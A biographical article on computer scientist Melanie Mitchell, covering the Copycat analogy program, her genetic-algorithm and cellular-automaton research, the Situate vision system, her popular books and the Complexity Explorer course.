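# Melanie Mitchell: her career from the Copycat program to the Santa Fe Institute

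## From teaching mathematics to Hofstadter's group and the Copycat program, to 1990

Melanie Mitchell is an American computer scientist who studies how people and machines make analogies and form abstract concepts. She is the James B. Alley Jr. Professor at the Santa Fe Institute (SFI), an independent research centre in New Mexico devoted to complex systems: systems of many simple interacting parts whose collective behaviour no central controller directs. Mitchell describes her current work as a bridge between that field, artificial intelligence (AI) and cognitive science. Her career, with dates from Mitchell's *Curriculum Vita*, runs as follows:

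- 1984–1990: graduate study at the University of Michigan, ending in a PhD in computer science
- 1990–1992: postdoctoral scholar, University of Michigan
- 1992–1999: research professor and director of the Adaptive Computation Program, SFI
- 1999–2000: technical staff member, Biophysics Group, Los Alamos National Laboratory
- 2000–2002: staff member, SFI
- 2002–2004: associate professor, then professor, OGI School of Science and Engineering, Oregon Health & Science University
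- 2004–2020: professor of computer science, Portland State University
- 2020 to the present: professor, SFI

Mitchell began her research with analogy-making and later came back to it. Making an analogy means seeing that two different situations share the same underlying structure. Her everyday example, in Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Training AI to Think With Analogies*, is a listener who hears a story and replies that the same thing happened to them. The events differ, but the listener has mapped one set onto the other. Abstraction is a closely related ability: forming a general concept from particular cases and applying it to new ones. For example, someone who knows about bridges over rivers can understand what "bridging the gender gap" means.

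### From variable stars to Michigan

Mitchell studied physics, astronomy and mathematics at Brown University and took no computer science there. She learned to program because astronomy required it. During an internship on variable stars, whose brightness rises and falls, she wrote her own tools to analyse their periods. Her first listed publication, from 1979, concerns period changes in two such stars. In the Computing Community Consortium's *Interview with Melanie Mitchell Part 1*, she recalled that the internships also made her less interested in astronomy, because most of the work was running programs on large data files, with little time at a telescope.

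After college she taught high-school mathematics in Manhattan. She turned towards AI because of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the 1979 book in which the AI researcher Douglas Hofstadter used mathematics, art and music to ask how intelligence can arise from parts that have none. Accounts differ on when she read it. In the Consortium's interview she said she read it in college, but according to a Santa Fe Institute profile she read it a few pages at a time on the subway to and from her teaching job, and Quanta Magazine also places it in that period. The later date fits better with her next step, which was to seek out Hofstadter and talk him into giving her an internship. Though she had taken only a handful of computer science courses, she applied to graduate school at the last minute and joined his new group at Michigan.

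Mitchell said in the interview that she wrote her dissertation with Hofstadter as adviser and John Holland as co-adviser, though her CV lists only Hofstadter. Holland, who invented genetic algorithms, taught a course at Michigan on adaptation in natural and artificial systems, and he belonged to a circle there that treated computing as something that happens in nature as well as in machines. On her examining committee, some of the computer scientists asked why her work was computer science, and the psychologists asked why it was psychology.

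### How Copycat works

Mitchell worked on Copycat, a program that solves letter-string analogy puzzles. Hofstadter had started the project in 1983 and supplied the founding ideas, which Mitchell turned into a working model whose behavior she compared with people's. In each puzzle, one string changes into another, and the solver must change a third string "in the same way". For example, if abc changes to abd, what does ijk change to? Almost everyone says ijl. One could also answer ijd, because the last letter became a d, or leave ijk unchanged, because it contains no c. Hofstadter and Mitchell report in *The Copycat Project* (1994) that people rarely offer these answers and find them less compelling even when they do.

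Small alterations make the puzzles much harder. Suppose aabc changes to aabd, and the new string is ijkk. Replacing the last letter by its successor gives ijkl, which ignores the doubled k. Solvers are tempted to treat the two k's as a unit and answer ijll, replacing the concept "letter" with "group of letters". Some people also take the doubled a into account. They pair aa with kk and c with i, so they read ijkk backwards, replace "successor" with "predecessor", and answer hjkk. Hofstadter and Mitchell call each of these substitutions a conceptual slippage, in which the solver identifies a concept in one situation with a related concept in the other. Something in the puzzle has to prompt the slippage. Nothing in plain ijk does, and hjk would be a bizarre answer there.

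Copycat stores its permanent knowledge in the Slipnet, a network of roughly 60 concepts. Each concept is a node, and the shorter the link between two nodes, the more easily one can slip into the other. Link lengths change during a run. For example, the link between "successor" and "predecessor" is labeled "opposite", which is itself a node. When "opposite" becomes active, every link with that label shrinks, including the one between "left" and "right", and all of those slippages become more likely. Each node also has a fixed conceptual depth, a number for how far the concept is from what is directly visible in the strings. "Opposite" is deeper than "successor", which is deeper than "a". Deep concepts stay active longer once activated, and they resist slipping.

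The strings themselves sit in the Workspace. At the start it holds only the letters, their order, and labels for those at the ends. A run adds structure to them:

- bonds between neighbouring letters, such as the successor bond from a to b
- groups of bonded letters
- bridges between items in different strings that play similar roles
- a rule that describes how the first string changed

Small pieces of code called codelets do all the building, and no part of the program directs the whole process. Scout codelets estimate whether a possible structure is promising, and effector codelets build it or tear down an existing one. Waiting codelets are held in a pool called the Coderack, and the program picks the next one at random, weighted by urgency. If it always ran the most urgent codelet, the others would never run, and one strong hint could shut out an alternative that many weak hints supported.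 Information flows both ways between structures and concept nodes. A new successor bond activates the "successor" node, and an active node adds codelets that search for more bonds of its kind.

The last component is temperature, a number between 0 and 100 that measures disorder in the Workspace. It is high when little structure exists and low when strong structures fit together, and it controls how random the program's choices are. Salience is the program's measure of how much attention an object should attract. If one object is twice as salient as another, a codelet is twice as likely to pick it at a middling temperature. At a very high temperature the two are almost equally likely to be picked, and at a very low one the more salient object is far more than twice as likely. Temperature can also rise again during a run, unlike in simulated annealing, an optimisation method in which randomness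 falls on a schedule set in advance.

Holland's influence is easiest to see here. Mitchell and Hofstadter defended the design in *The Role of Computational Temperature in a Computer Model of Concepts* (1989) with Holland's analysis of the "two-armed bandit", a slot machine with two arms whose payoff rates the gambler does not know. The best strategy is to exponentially increase the odds of pulling the arm that looks better but never abandon the other, since the evidence against it is only statistical. In Copycat, each possible way of structuring a puzzle corresponds to an arm, and falling temperature produces the exponential shift. This extrapolates from two fixed arms to a vast number of paths that the program constructs as it goes, so it makes the design plausible but does not prove it optimal for these puzzles.

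### Two puzzles worked through

Copycat solves ijk in a few steps. Codelets bond the letters of abc and ijk into two groups that both run forwards through the alphabet, and build bridges from a to i, b to j and c to k. The rule for the first change is "replace the rightmost letter by its successor". Every bridge links letters in matching positions, so no concept needs to slip and the rule applies unchanged, giving ijl.

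Change the target to xyz and the same reading fails. The 1989 paper follows one run in detail. Temperature begins at 100. Codelets link c to z, since both are rightmost, and temperature falls to 76, then to 71 as more bonds appear. Soon abc and xyz both stand as forward-running groups with a full set of bridges between them, and temperature is close to zero. The program then tries to apply the rule and cannot, because z has no successor. (Many people answer xya, but Hofstadter and Mitchell deliberately made the alphabet non-circular to force a rethink.)

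The failure sends temperature back to 100, so structures that had been secure break easily. It also strongly activates the node for Z, and activation spreads to "last letter of the alphabet" and then to "first letter of the alphabet". A bridge from a to z becomes possible, though it needs two slippages, leftmost to rightmost and first to last. Once the bridge is in place, codelets begin to rebuild xyz as a group running backwards from z, the mirror image of abc, and temperature drops to 60 and keeps falling. "Successor" slips to "predecessor", the translated rule becomes "replace the leftmost letter by its predecessor", and the answer is wyz.

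Because so many choices are random, different runs give different answers, and this was an unusual run. On most attempts the bridge from a to z either never formed or soon broke. In 1989 the program found wyz only rarely. It more often gave one of three other answers:

| Answer for xyz | Rule behind it |
|---|---|
| xyd | Replace the rightmost letter by d |
| xyz | Replace every c by d |
| yyz | Replace the leftmost letter by its successor |

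The answer yyz is an interesting near miss, with "rightmost" slipping to "leftmost" but "successor" staying put.

Mitchell later tallied the program's answers over 1,000 runs on another puzzle, in which abc changes to abd and the target is mrrjjj. By far the most frequent answer was mrrkkk, which is also the most common answer among people. The program can also reach mrrjjjj by matching the group lengths 1, 2, 3 to a, b, c and lengthening the last group by one. Well after building temperature into the program, Hofstadter and Mitchell realised that its final value could serve as a rough measure of an answer's quality, with lower values for answers that rest on more coherent structure. The most frequent answer does not necessarily have the lowest final temperature.

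In the Consortium's interview, Mitchell said that Copycat matched her human subjects "to some extent", which seems a fair summary. Its most frequent answers tended to be the ones people suggest most, and its final temperatures often agreed with people's sense of which answers were good. It occasionally gave odd answers that almost no person would, for instance by grouping the letters rss in ppqqrrss. Two other limitations matter more for a model of thinking. Copycat could not explain why one answer was better than another, and it began every run in the same state, so it learned nothing from one puzzle to the next.

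Mitchell received her PhD in 1990 and published the full account of Copycat, with the formulas and parameter values, as *Analogy-Making as Perception* (1993). As the title suggests, she argues that deciding how to describe a situation and finding what it resembles are a single process, much like recognising a face or a melody.

### What a letter world can prove

The puzzles were part of an ambitious project. Hofstadter's group at Indiana University, the Center for Research on Concepts and Cognition, holds that analogy-making is the core of cognition and happens many times a second, whenever a person recognises something new as an instance of something familiar. Mitchell has made a similar argument. She told Quanta Magazine that some people regard prediction, common sense or the retrieval of useful memories as the key to AI, but that analogy is central to each of them. For example, a driver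 in an unfamiliar situation draws on similar ones, and people work out what others are thinking partly by analogy with themselves.

The obvious objection to Copycat is that a program with a few dozen hand-picked concepts, working on letter strings its designers invented, shows little about thought in general. Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998) made the most developed version of this case. They had built a rival program, the Structure-Mapping Engine, which matches descriptions of two situations by their pattern of relations. Hofstadter's group had criticised it for separating the matching from building the descriptions, and Forbus and Gentner's team defended the separation. They also argued that analogy matters most when it carries ideas from one domain into another, as when an atom is compared to the solar system, and that a model confined to one domain cannot capture this. Results from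 a single microworld might reflect only the quirks of that microworld.

Hofstadter and Mitchell had already answered in *The Copycat Project* that the letters are stand-ins. "Successor" represents any relation between different things, such as "parent of" or "employed by", and a group like abc represents anything held together by those relations, such as a family or a workplace. They wrote that sameness and one other relation are enough to generate an inexhaustible variety of structures. They left out the shapes and sounds of letters, the words that strings might spell, and nearly all arithmetic, so that solutions could not depend on anything specific to the alphabet. They thought a small domain would expose the general problem more clearly than a realistic one.

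The reply succeeds against the charge that Copycat is only about letters. The answer mrrjjjj, for example, applies the idea of succession from the alphabet to the lengths of groups, which is at least a small-scale transfer between domains. The reply gives weaker support to the claim that the mechanism is general, because Hofstadter and Mitchell chose the concepts and assigned the depths themselves, favouring concepts they had seen prove useful across many situations. A person faces the same task with an enormous number of concepts that nobody has ranked in advance. Copycat did not test whether codelets and temperature could still find the relevant few under those conditions. Mitchell conceded to Quanta Magazine that although the program worked well on letter strings, she and Hofstadter had no answer to "how do we scale this up". She thought the structure-mapping programs were also limited,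 because they could match "revolves around" in the solar system with "revolves around" in the atom but had no internal model of what revolving is.

A decade after her doctorate, Mitchell valued Copycat for a somewhat different reason. In a 2000 paper written largely for immune system researchers, she wrote that the program's major contribution was to show how a central part of cognition can be modelled as a decentralised complex system, like an insect colony or the immune system.

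## Genetic algorithms and cellular automata at Santa Fe and Los Alamos, 1990 to 2002

After her doctorate, Mitchell stayed at Michigan on a three-year fellowship from the Michigan Society of Fellows. She moved to SFI in 1992, before the fellowship ended in 1993, and directed the Adaptive Computation Program there for seven years. She then spent a year at Los Alamos, a US government laboratory near SFI in New Mexico, and returned to SFI, where she stayed until 2002.

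SFI has no departments and awards no degrees. It keeps a small resident faculty from many disciplines and works with a much larger circle of researchers who hold posts elsewhere. Among Mitchell's collaborators, James Crutchfield was also a physicist at Berkeley, Stephanie Forrest was a computer scientist at the University of New Mexico, and John Holland was still at Michigan. SFI teaches some short courses, and Mitchell co-led grants for its Complex Systems Summer School from 1999 to 2002.

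Less of Mitchell's published work came from her year at Los Alamos. She lists a 1999 paper on using a genetic algorithm to extract features from images, and she held a $150,000 laboratory grant in 2000 to study computing with spiking neurons, which communicate in brief pulses. In most of her research in these years, she studied when genetic algorithms work better than simpler methods and whether they can design systems that compute without a central controller.

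### How a genetic algorithm works

A genetic algorithm improves a whole population of candidate solutions at once. Each candidate is usually a string of 0s and 1s. The basic procedure is:

1. Generate a population of random strings.
2. Score each string by how well it solves the problem. This score is its fitness.
3. Pick parents, favouring strings with high fitness.
4. Cut two parents at the same random point and swap the pieces (crossover).
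5. Flip a few bits of the offspring at random (mutation).
6. Return to step 2 with the new population, and repeat for many generations.

Holland's Building Block Hypothesis was an explanation of why genetic algorithms should work. It held that short patterns of bits that raise fitness spread through the population, and that crossover then joins patterns from different parents into longer and better ones. Mitchell, Forrest and Holland designed a set of artificial problems, the Royal Road functions, to study this process in its simplest form.

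### The Royal Road

In the basic version, a string has 64 bits, divided into eight blocks of eight. Each block of all 1s adds 8 points to the score, and any other block adds nothing, even if seven of its bits are 1s. The best string is therefore all 1s and scores 64. Crossover should do well, since a parent with the first block complete and a parent with the fifth complete can produce a child with both. A hill climber, which keeps a single string and changes one bit at a time, should struggle because its score doesn't rise until a whole block is complete.

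Mitchell, Holland and Forrest (1994), in *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, reported 200 runs each of a genetic algorithm and three hill climbers. The genetic algorithm needed 61,334 evaluations on average to find the best string. Two standard hill climbers, which move only when a change raises the score, never found it within 256,000. Random-mutation hill climbing, a simpler method, flips one random bit at a time and keeps the change unless the score falls. It needed 6,179 evaluations on average, about a tenth as many as the genetic algorithm. Mitchell and Forrest (1998), in *Fitness Landscapes*, point out that accepting changes that leave the score equal lets it wander across plateaus where the other two hill climbers get stuck.

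The genetic algorithm was slow partly because of what the researchers called hitchhiking. When a string completes a block, its high score gives it many offspring, so any 0s elsewhere in the string, especially those close to the block, spread through the population along with it. The population soon becomes nearly uniform at those positions, so crossover has little left to combine.

The researchers also calculated how long the successful hill climber should take. It needs about 301 evaluations to complete one block of eight. Later blocks take longer because more of its flips are wasted on blocks that are already complete. The expected total is 301.2 × 8 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8), or 6,549, reasonably close to the measured 6,179.

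They then analysed an idealised genetic algorithm that is given the correct blocks in advance. It draws a new random string each time and saves any new correct block it finds. For N blocks of K bits it needs roughly 2^K × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N) evaluations, 1/N as many as the hill climber. That is about 700 on the 64-bit problem, and the real genetic algorithm needed nearly 90 times as many. The idealised version can't be used in practice because it requires knowing the answer, but it gives a lower limit and shows that the speed should come from sampling every block independently and at once.

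The group therefore changed the problem, doubling the string to 128 bits and making each advance worth only a small increase in fitness, so that no early success could take over the population. The genetic algorithm now reached the intermediate levels much faster than the hill climber, and it reached the third level about twice as often. Neither method reached the fourth within a million evaluations. Mitchell and her co-authors called these results preliminary, and by then they had twice shaped the problem to suit the method. The experiments better support the negative conclusion that useful building blocks alone do not make a genetic algorithm the right tool.

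### Evolving cellular automata

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update their states by the same local rule. Mitchell and Crutchfield, with Rajarshi Das and others, used a circle of 149 cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. A cell's next state depended on its own state and those of the three cells on either side. The task was for every cell to end up at 1 if more than half the cells held 1 at the start, and at 0 otherwise.

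An ordinary computer can do this by counting, but the automaton has no component that counts, and information travels at most three cells per step. The obvious rule, in which each cell adopts the majority state of its seven-cell neighbourhood, fails completely because it produces solid stretches of 0s and 1s whose borders never move.

Seven cells can form 128 different neighbourhoods, so a rule is a list of 128 output bits, and 2^128 rules are possible, about 3.4 × 10^38. Mitchell, Crutchfield and Das searched this space with a genetic algorithm, which they describe in *Evolving Cellular Automata with Genetic Algorithms* (1996). They began with 100 random rules and ran each on 100 starting rows. A rule's fitness was the fraction of rows it classified correctly, with no credit for a final row that was almost uniform. The algorithm copied the best 20 rules unchanged and bred the other 80 from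 them, flipping two bits in each. It repeated this for 100 generations, with new starting rows each time.

If each cell in a starting row is set by a coin flip, nearly every row is close to half 1s, which makes it as hard as possible to classify. With such rows the algorithm rarely began to improve its rules, so the researchers used rows whose share of 1s was spread evenly from none to all. This helped early on, but once the rules were good, the rows were too easy to drive further improvement.

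Crutchfield, Mitchell and Das sorted the results of 300 runs in *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata* (2003). Eleven runs produced rules that gave the same answer to almost every row. Another 280 produced "block-expanding" rules. These turn everything to 0 unless the row contains a long enough run of 1s, in which case they spread that run over the whole circle (or the same with 0s and 1s exchanged). Long runs of 1s are more common in rows with many 1s, so this is a decent guess, but distant parts of the row never exchange information.

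The other nine runs produced more interesting rules, under which areas dense in 1s quickly become solid 1s and sparse areas become solid 0s. In the best-studied example, where 1s on the left meet 0s on the right, the border stays put. Where 0s on the left meet 1s on the right, a checkerboard of alternating 0s and 1s opens up and grows by one cell per step in each direction, so the smaller of the two neighbouring regions disappears first. If that is the region of 0s, the border between the checkerboard and the 1s beyond it then moves at three cells per step, catches up with the checkerboard's far edge and leaves only 1s behind. This process repeats over larger and larger regions until one state fills the row.

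Crutchfield and his colleagues call the borders "particles" because they keep their form as they move and carry information across the row. Crutchfield and James Hanson had developed a way to filter out the regular regions so that only the particles remain. The group then built models containing only the particles, their speeds and the outcomes of their collisions. For most of the rules they tried, the models predicted the rule's accuracy to within a few percent, and the largest error was about 8%. This is fairly strong evidence that the particles perform the computation and are not just a convenient way to describe the pictures.

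### Did evolution beat human design?

Short accounts of Mitchell's career credit her with showing that genetic algorithms could find better solutions to this majority problem, but whether that is right depends on what those solutions are compared with. The natural comparison is GKL, a rule that Peter Gács, Georgy Kurdyumov and Leonid Levin published in 1978. They designed it to study reliable computation, but it also classifies majorities well. A cell in state 0 takes the majority state among itself, its nearest left neighbour and the cell three to its left, and a cell in state 1 does the same on its right.

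Das, Mitchell and Crutchfield (1994), in *A Genetic Algorithm Discovers Particle-Based Computation in Cellular Automata*, tested the rules on 10,000 coin-flip rows, the hard kind. The fractions they classified correctly were:

| Rule | 149 cells | 599 cells | 999 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local majority vote | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Block-expanding, evolved | 0.652 | 0.515 | 0.503 |
| Best particle rule, evolved | 0.769 | 0.725 | 0.714 |
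| GKL, designed by hand | 0.816 | 0.766 | 0.757 |

The group's best evolved rule was far better than the naive design but clearly worse than GKL. A particle rule in the later paper was slightly better, at 0.775 on 149 cells, but still clearly worse than GKL.

Later researchers who built on Mitchell's work did evolve rules that beat the human-designed GKL. David Andre, Forrest Bennett and John Koza reached 0.828 on 149 cells with genetic programming, a related method, using about 2,500 times as much computation. Hugues Juillé and Jordan Pollack reached 0.863 by letting the test rows evolve alongside the rules. Crutchfield and colleagues objected that the accuracy of Juillé and Pollack's rule falls faster than GKL's as the row gets longer, but their figures hardly show this up to 999 cells, where the rule still scored 0.804. Das and others proved that no rule of this type classifies every row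 correctly at every length.

### Revisiting the edge of chaos

The project had started as a check on a 1988 result by Norman Packard. In the late 1980s many complex systems researchers were attracted to the idea that computation flourishes at the "edge of chaos", between orderly and random-looking behaviour. Christopher Langton had tied the idea to a number, lambda, which for these automata is the fraction of 1s among the rule's output bits. As lambda rises from 0 towards 1/2, the average rule's behaviour goes from static to periodic to complex to chaotic. Langton proposed that rules capable of complex computation are most likely to lie near the transition to chaos. Packard tested this by evolving rules for the majority task. His populations clustered around lambda values of 0.24 and 0.83, close to the two transition regions, and he concluded that evolution favours the edge of chaos.

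In *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos* (1993), Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield ran a similar experiment 30 times and got a very different result. Their rules clustered around lambda values of 0.43 and 0.57, with none in the transition regions. They also argued that good rules should have a lambda near 1/2, because the majority task treats 0s and 1s alike, and a rule whose table has more of one than the other will misclassify some rows of cells. The GKL rule, which outperformed every rule they evolved, has a lambda of exactly 1/2.

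Mitchell and her colleagues could not say what had produced Packard's result. Some of his settings were unavailable, so they chose reasonable values and checked that small changes made no difference. They also added a mechanism like Packard's for keeping the population diverse, but this did not reproduce his clusters. Their best guess was that his program had some feature he had not reported. Ten years later Crutchfield and his colleagues wrote that they had traced the result to an artifact of Packard's program, but the 1993 paper had not established this. Neither Packard nor Langton seems to have published a reply, though Mitchell and her colleagues thanked both in the 1993 paper for helpful discussions.

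The re-run removed the main experimental support for the edge-of-chaos hypothesis but did not disprove it. Mitchell and her co-authors acknowledged that a task that forces good rules towards 1/2 is a poor test of where computation is possible in general. The paper also reports that the genetic algorithm easily beat a steepest-ascent hill climber on the majority task, but that kind of hill climber had also failed on the Royal Road, where the random-mutation kind had won.

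### The textbook and the Wolfram review

Mitchell's textbook *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms* (1996) presents the method both as an engineering tool and as a way for scientists to model evolution. That year she and Richard Belew also edited *Adaptive Individuals in Evolving Populations*, a collection on how learning and evolution affect each other.

In October 2002, shortly after she moved to Oregon, *Science* published "Is the Universe a Universal Computer?", her review of *A New Kind of Science* by the physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram. A universal computer can carry out any computation, given the right program. Wolfram argues that almost all processes that are not obviously simple are computations of equivalent sophistication. One of his main examples is rule 110, a cellular automaton with only eight entries in its rule table. His assistant Matthew Cook proved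 that it is universal.

Nine years earlier, in the edge-of-chaos paper, Mitchell and her co-authors had argued against giving universality this much weight. An automaton may be universal only when someone carefully engineers its starting row, and a natural process is extremely unlikely to begin in such a state. Knowing that turbulence, for example, could in principle run any program would reveal little about what turbulence actually does. They accepted that universality matters in mathematics, but thought scientists would learn more by asking what a system computes from the starting conditions that actually occur.

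## Computer vision, two popular books and Complexity Explorer in the Oregon years, 2002 to 2019

Mitchell moved to Oregon in August 2002 to join the OGI School of Science and Engineering. She left for Portland State University in autumn 2004 and stayed there until 2020.

She kept close ties to SFI throughout. She was an external professor there, sat on its science board, and directed its Complex Systems Summer School again in 2004 and 2005. From 2010 she also organised short SFI courses on complexity in several American cities.

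Mitchell increasingly studied images. In her CV, she lists work with her student Payel Ghosh on genetic algorithms that outline the prostate in medical scans, and work with Garrett Kenyon of Los Alamos on models of vision. For her main project of the later Portland years, she returned to Copycat. In 2014 the National Science Foundation gave her $450,000 to combine analogy-making with deep networks, many-layered programs that learn from examples.

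### Recognising a visual situation

By then deep networks were good at finding a dog or a person in a photograph. It is harder to tell whether the photograph shows a person walking a dog. It may show several people, only one of them with the dog, and the leash may be a faint line that looks like many others. Mitchell's group built a program called Situate for this kind of problem. *Semantic Image Retrieval via Active Grounding of Visual Situations* (Quinn, Conser and colleagues, 2017) describes the program in detail.

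The user tells Situate to expect a dog-walker, a dog and a leash. It learns from 400 photographs in which people have drawn boxes around all three. It learns what each object looks like, using features from a network already trained on other images. It also learns how the boxes tend to relate in position, size and shape, and stores this as a multivariate Gaussian (a bell curve in many variables). Once Situate has found a dog, it uses the Gaussian to narrow down where the walker and leash should be and how big they should look.

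The search resembles Copycat's. Small agents, much like codelets, run one at a time in a random order and propose boxes in a shared Workspace. "Explorers" sample places where an object is currently likely, and "refiners" adjust promising boxes. A third kind of agent supplies candidates from Faster-RCNN, a widely used object detector that the group had retrained on the same photographs. Situate scores each proposal on whether the box looks like the object and whether it fits the other objects found so far.

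The paper describes one run on a photograph with more than one person and a small, hard-to-see leash. The first agent proposes a poor box for the dog-walker, and Situate discards it. At step 3 it accepts Faster-RCNN's highest-confidence candidate, who is the wrong person. At step 5 it finds the dog, which isn't where the learned model predicts that person's dog would be. By step 16 it has also accepted a leash that fits the wrong walker well and the dog badly.

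Every detection is provisional, so the agents keep looking. An explorer proposes a second person, who looks like a dog-walker and also fits the position of the dog. This person replaces the first, which leaves the old leash with little support, and a better candidate replaces it too. The person, dog and leash now fit together, and the run ends. The photograph's final score is a geometric mean of the support for each object, so one weak detection lowers the whole score.

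The group tested the program by ranking each of 100 new dog-walking photographs against 400 other images, some of which showed people with dogs in other situations. The table gives the fraction of dog-walking photographs that came first, in the top two, and so on. The scene-graph method is an earlier system that scores the relationships between pairs of objects.

| Method | First | Top 2 | Top 10 | Top 100 |
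|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situate | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Situate without learned relationships | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| Faster-RCNN alone | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| Scene graphs | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.87 |

Situate did best in every column, though Faster-RCNN nearly matched it by the top 100. The learned relationships clearly helped, but for first place their benefit was smaller than the typical variation between single runs. The absolute figures may also be somewhat inflated, because the group took the dog-walking photographs itself and drew the others from a public collection, so the two sets could differ in style. That would affect all four methods, so it matters less for the comparison.

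The bigger limitation is that Quinn and colleagues tested only one situation. They believed the approach would generalise but had not yet shown this. Situate also could not make the conceptual slippages that Copycat was built around. Most people would accept a cyclist or a wheelchair user with a dog on a leash as "walking the dog". Recognising such cases was one of the project's original aims, but Quinn and colleagues left it for future work.

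### *Complexity: A Guided Tour*

Mitchell's first book for general readers came out in 2009. It introduces the ideas behind complex systems research, including chaos, information, computation and evolution. It then covers genetic algorithms, cellular automata and Copycat, much of it her own work, and ends with networks and how features of living things scale with body size.

Mitchell openly acknowledges that her field has no agreed definition of complexity. She recalls organising a panel of prominent SFI researchers at the 2004 summer school, where a student asked how they defined the term. The panellists laughed, then each gave a different definition.

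She discusses several proposed measures of complexity and finds problems with all of them. Amount of DNA is a poor measure because some amoebas have far more of it than people. Shannon entropy, roughly how unpredictable a message is, is highest for random noise, which hardly anyone would call complex. The physicist Charles Bennett's "logical depth" is the number of steps a computer needs to produce an object from its shortest description. This is closer to what people mean by complexity, but there is usually no practical way to find the shortest description of anything in nature.

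Mitchell settles for a working definition of a complex system as one that has many simple parts and no central control, shows complex collective behaviour, processes information, and adapts through learning or evolution. The definition itself uses the word "complex", so it identifies a subject but gives no way to measure complexity. She thinks this is acceptable for a young science, and points out that physicists used "force" and biologists used "gene" long before either term was clear.

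The book won the 2010 Science Book Award of Phi Beta Kappa, an American academic honour society, and made the twelve-book longlist for the Royal Society's science book prize.

### Complexity Explorer

In 2010 Mitchell and Ginger Richardson, vice president for education at the Santa Fe Institute (SFI), started thinking about an online course. The John Templeton Foundation funded it through a three-year, $5 million grant to SFI in autumn 2011. According to SFI, the grant supported three research projects and one education project. The education project was Complexity Explorer, a website with courses, simulations and teaching materials on complex systems.

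Mitchell taught Complexity Explorer's first course, Introduction to Complexity, from February to July 2013. It was free, had no prerequisites and used parts of her 2009 book. Complexity Explorer's *Introduction to Complexity (Spring 2013)* gives an enrolment of 7,007. About 1,200 people, or 17%, finished, which was high for a free online course. In Marshall's 2013 interview, *Q&A with Melanie Mitchell on SFI’s massive open online course in complexity*, Mitchell said she wanted students to see that interactions matter at least as much as the things interacting.

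Published enrolment figures for the course vary. Mitchell's CV and her Santa Fe Institute profile both give over 25,000, while the institute's *Melanie Mitchell receives award for science communication* (2025) gives nearly 60,000. The smaller number is almost certainly an old running total, because it is far too big for the first session and fits the count of about 27,000 after five sessions that the institute reported in about 2016. By autumn 2019 the total had passed 38,000. The latest figure, from Complexity Explorer's *Reflecting on Intro to Complexity* (2026), is 60,000 learners in more than 165 countries. The platform as a whole had more than 90,000 sign-ups by October 2025.

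The course's completion rate averaged 13.1% over the first five sessions, which suggests that roughly 3,500 of the 27,000 people who enrolled finished it. In April 2018 the course became available year-round so that students could work at their own pace. Templeton's funding ended in 2017, and user contributions and SFI have paid for the platform since.

### The barrier of meaning

In October 2018, Mitchell and fellow computer scientists Barbara Grosz and Dawn Song brought thirty researchers to SFI for a three-day workshop called "Artificial Intelligence and the Barrier of Meaning". The mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota had wondered in 1986 whether AI would ever crash the "barrier of meaning". Mitchell made her own case in a *New York Times* essay on 5 November, reprinted in a journal as *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning* (Mitchell, 2019).

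She argued that AI systems were impressive on narrow tasks but failed in ways that people don't. Her phone transcribed "bareheaded man" as "bear headed man". In a sentence about putting a pig in a pen, Google Translate used the French word for a writing pen. Researchers had found that pasting a small elephant into a picture of a living room made vision programs misidentify other objects in it. Programs that played a video game at a superhuman level failed if someone moved the paddle. Attackers could exploit such weaknesses, for instance with stickers that made a stop sign register as a yield sign.

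Mitchell's explanation for all of this was that the programs did not understand, in any humanlike way, what they were processing. People have common sense about how objects and other people behave, and they use abstraction and analogy to adapt what they know to new situations. She doubted that bigger networks and more data would supply these abilities, and wanted AI researchers to go back to studying intelligence together with other sciences. In the meantime, she thought the greatest danger from AI was that people would trust it too much.

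The errors are good evidence that the systems of 2018 relied on different cues from those people use. It is harder to conclude that the systems lacked understanding, because nobody at the workshop had a definition of the term. Mitchell (2020), in *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI*, reports that the participants instead listed things that go along with understanding in people and animals, including early knowledge of objects and other minds, causal models of the world, the ability to monitor one's own thinking and, more controversially, having a body.

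One participant proposed a test of understanding in which a machine that understands "jump" should jump when told to, recognise when others are jumping, act out a jump with two fingers, and avoid hitting the ceiling. Another doubted that understanding is a single thing, and thought that anyone who believed it was should show this with data on human minds and brains. Mitchell replied much as she had about complexity, again using the examples of "gene" and "force".

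Existing benchmarks did not settle the matter either. Programs had quickly passed the human score on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, but were still poor at question-answering in general. The test contained statistical patterns that let them do well without understanding what they read. The Winograd Schema Challenge was designed to exclude such shortcuts, but researchers found some there too. Some participants wanted a constant supply of new tests, while others thought the field should stop organising itself around benchmarks.

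Mitchell was more confident in her essay than in her workshop report. In the essay she was "certain" that forecasts of human-level AI, including one for the mid-2020s, would fall short. In the report she wrote that researchers were still debating whether more data or more layers would be enough. Bigger networks and more data did advance the field considerably, above all with large language models, which are trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. When SFI held a second workshop on the barrier of meaning in April 2023, Mitchell told the institute that these models had many people asking whether AI had now learned what human language means.

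### *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*

Mitchell's second popular book, published in October 2019, opens with a 2014 meeting at Google, where Hofstadter told a room of AI researchers that their progress terrified him. His main fear was that intelligence and creativity would turn out to be easy to produce with shallow tricks, not that machines would turn on people. A program by the composer David Cope had written pieces in the style of Chopin that fooled trained musicians, and this shook Hofstadter's belief that such music could only come from deep human experience. He also feared that machines would soon leave people behind as relics.

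In the rest of the book, Mitchell tries to work out whether AI was as close to human intelligence as Hofstadter feared. She explains how programs of the time recognised images, played games and handled language, and she argues that they often learned something other than what their designers intended. The Christian Science Monitor's *Fears about robot overlords are (perhaps) premature* retells her story of a graduate student who trained a network to pick out photographs of animals. The network had instead learned to pick out blurry backgrounds, which are common in nature photography. Mitchell's group had published on such background cues in 2011.

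Her other main argument concerns common sense. No training set can cover the world's endless unusual situations. A driver who has never seen a snowman beside the road still knows that it won't walk across, but a self-driving car may not. Mitchell concluded in 2019 that machines were far from general intelligence and that there was no sign of superintelligence coming. She thinks people overestimate AI because they don't realize how complex their own intelligence is.

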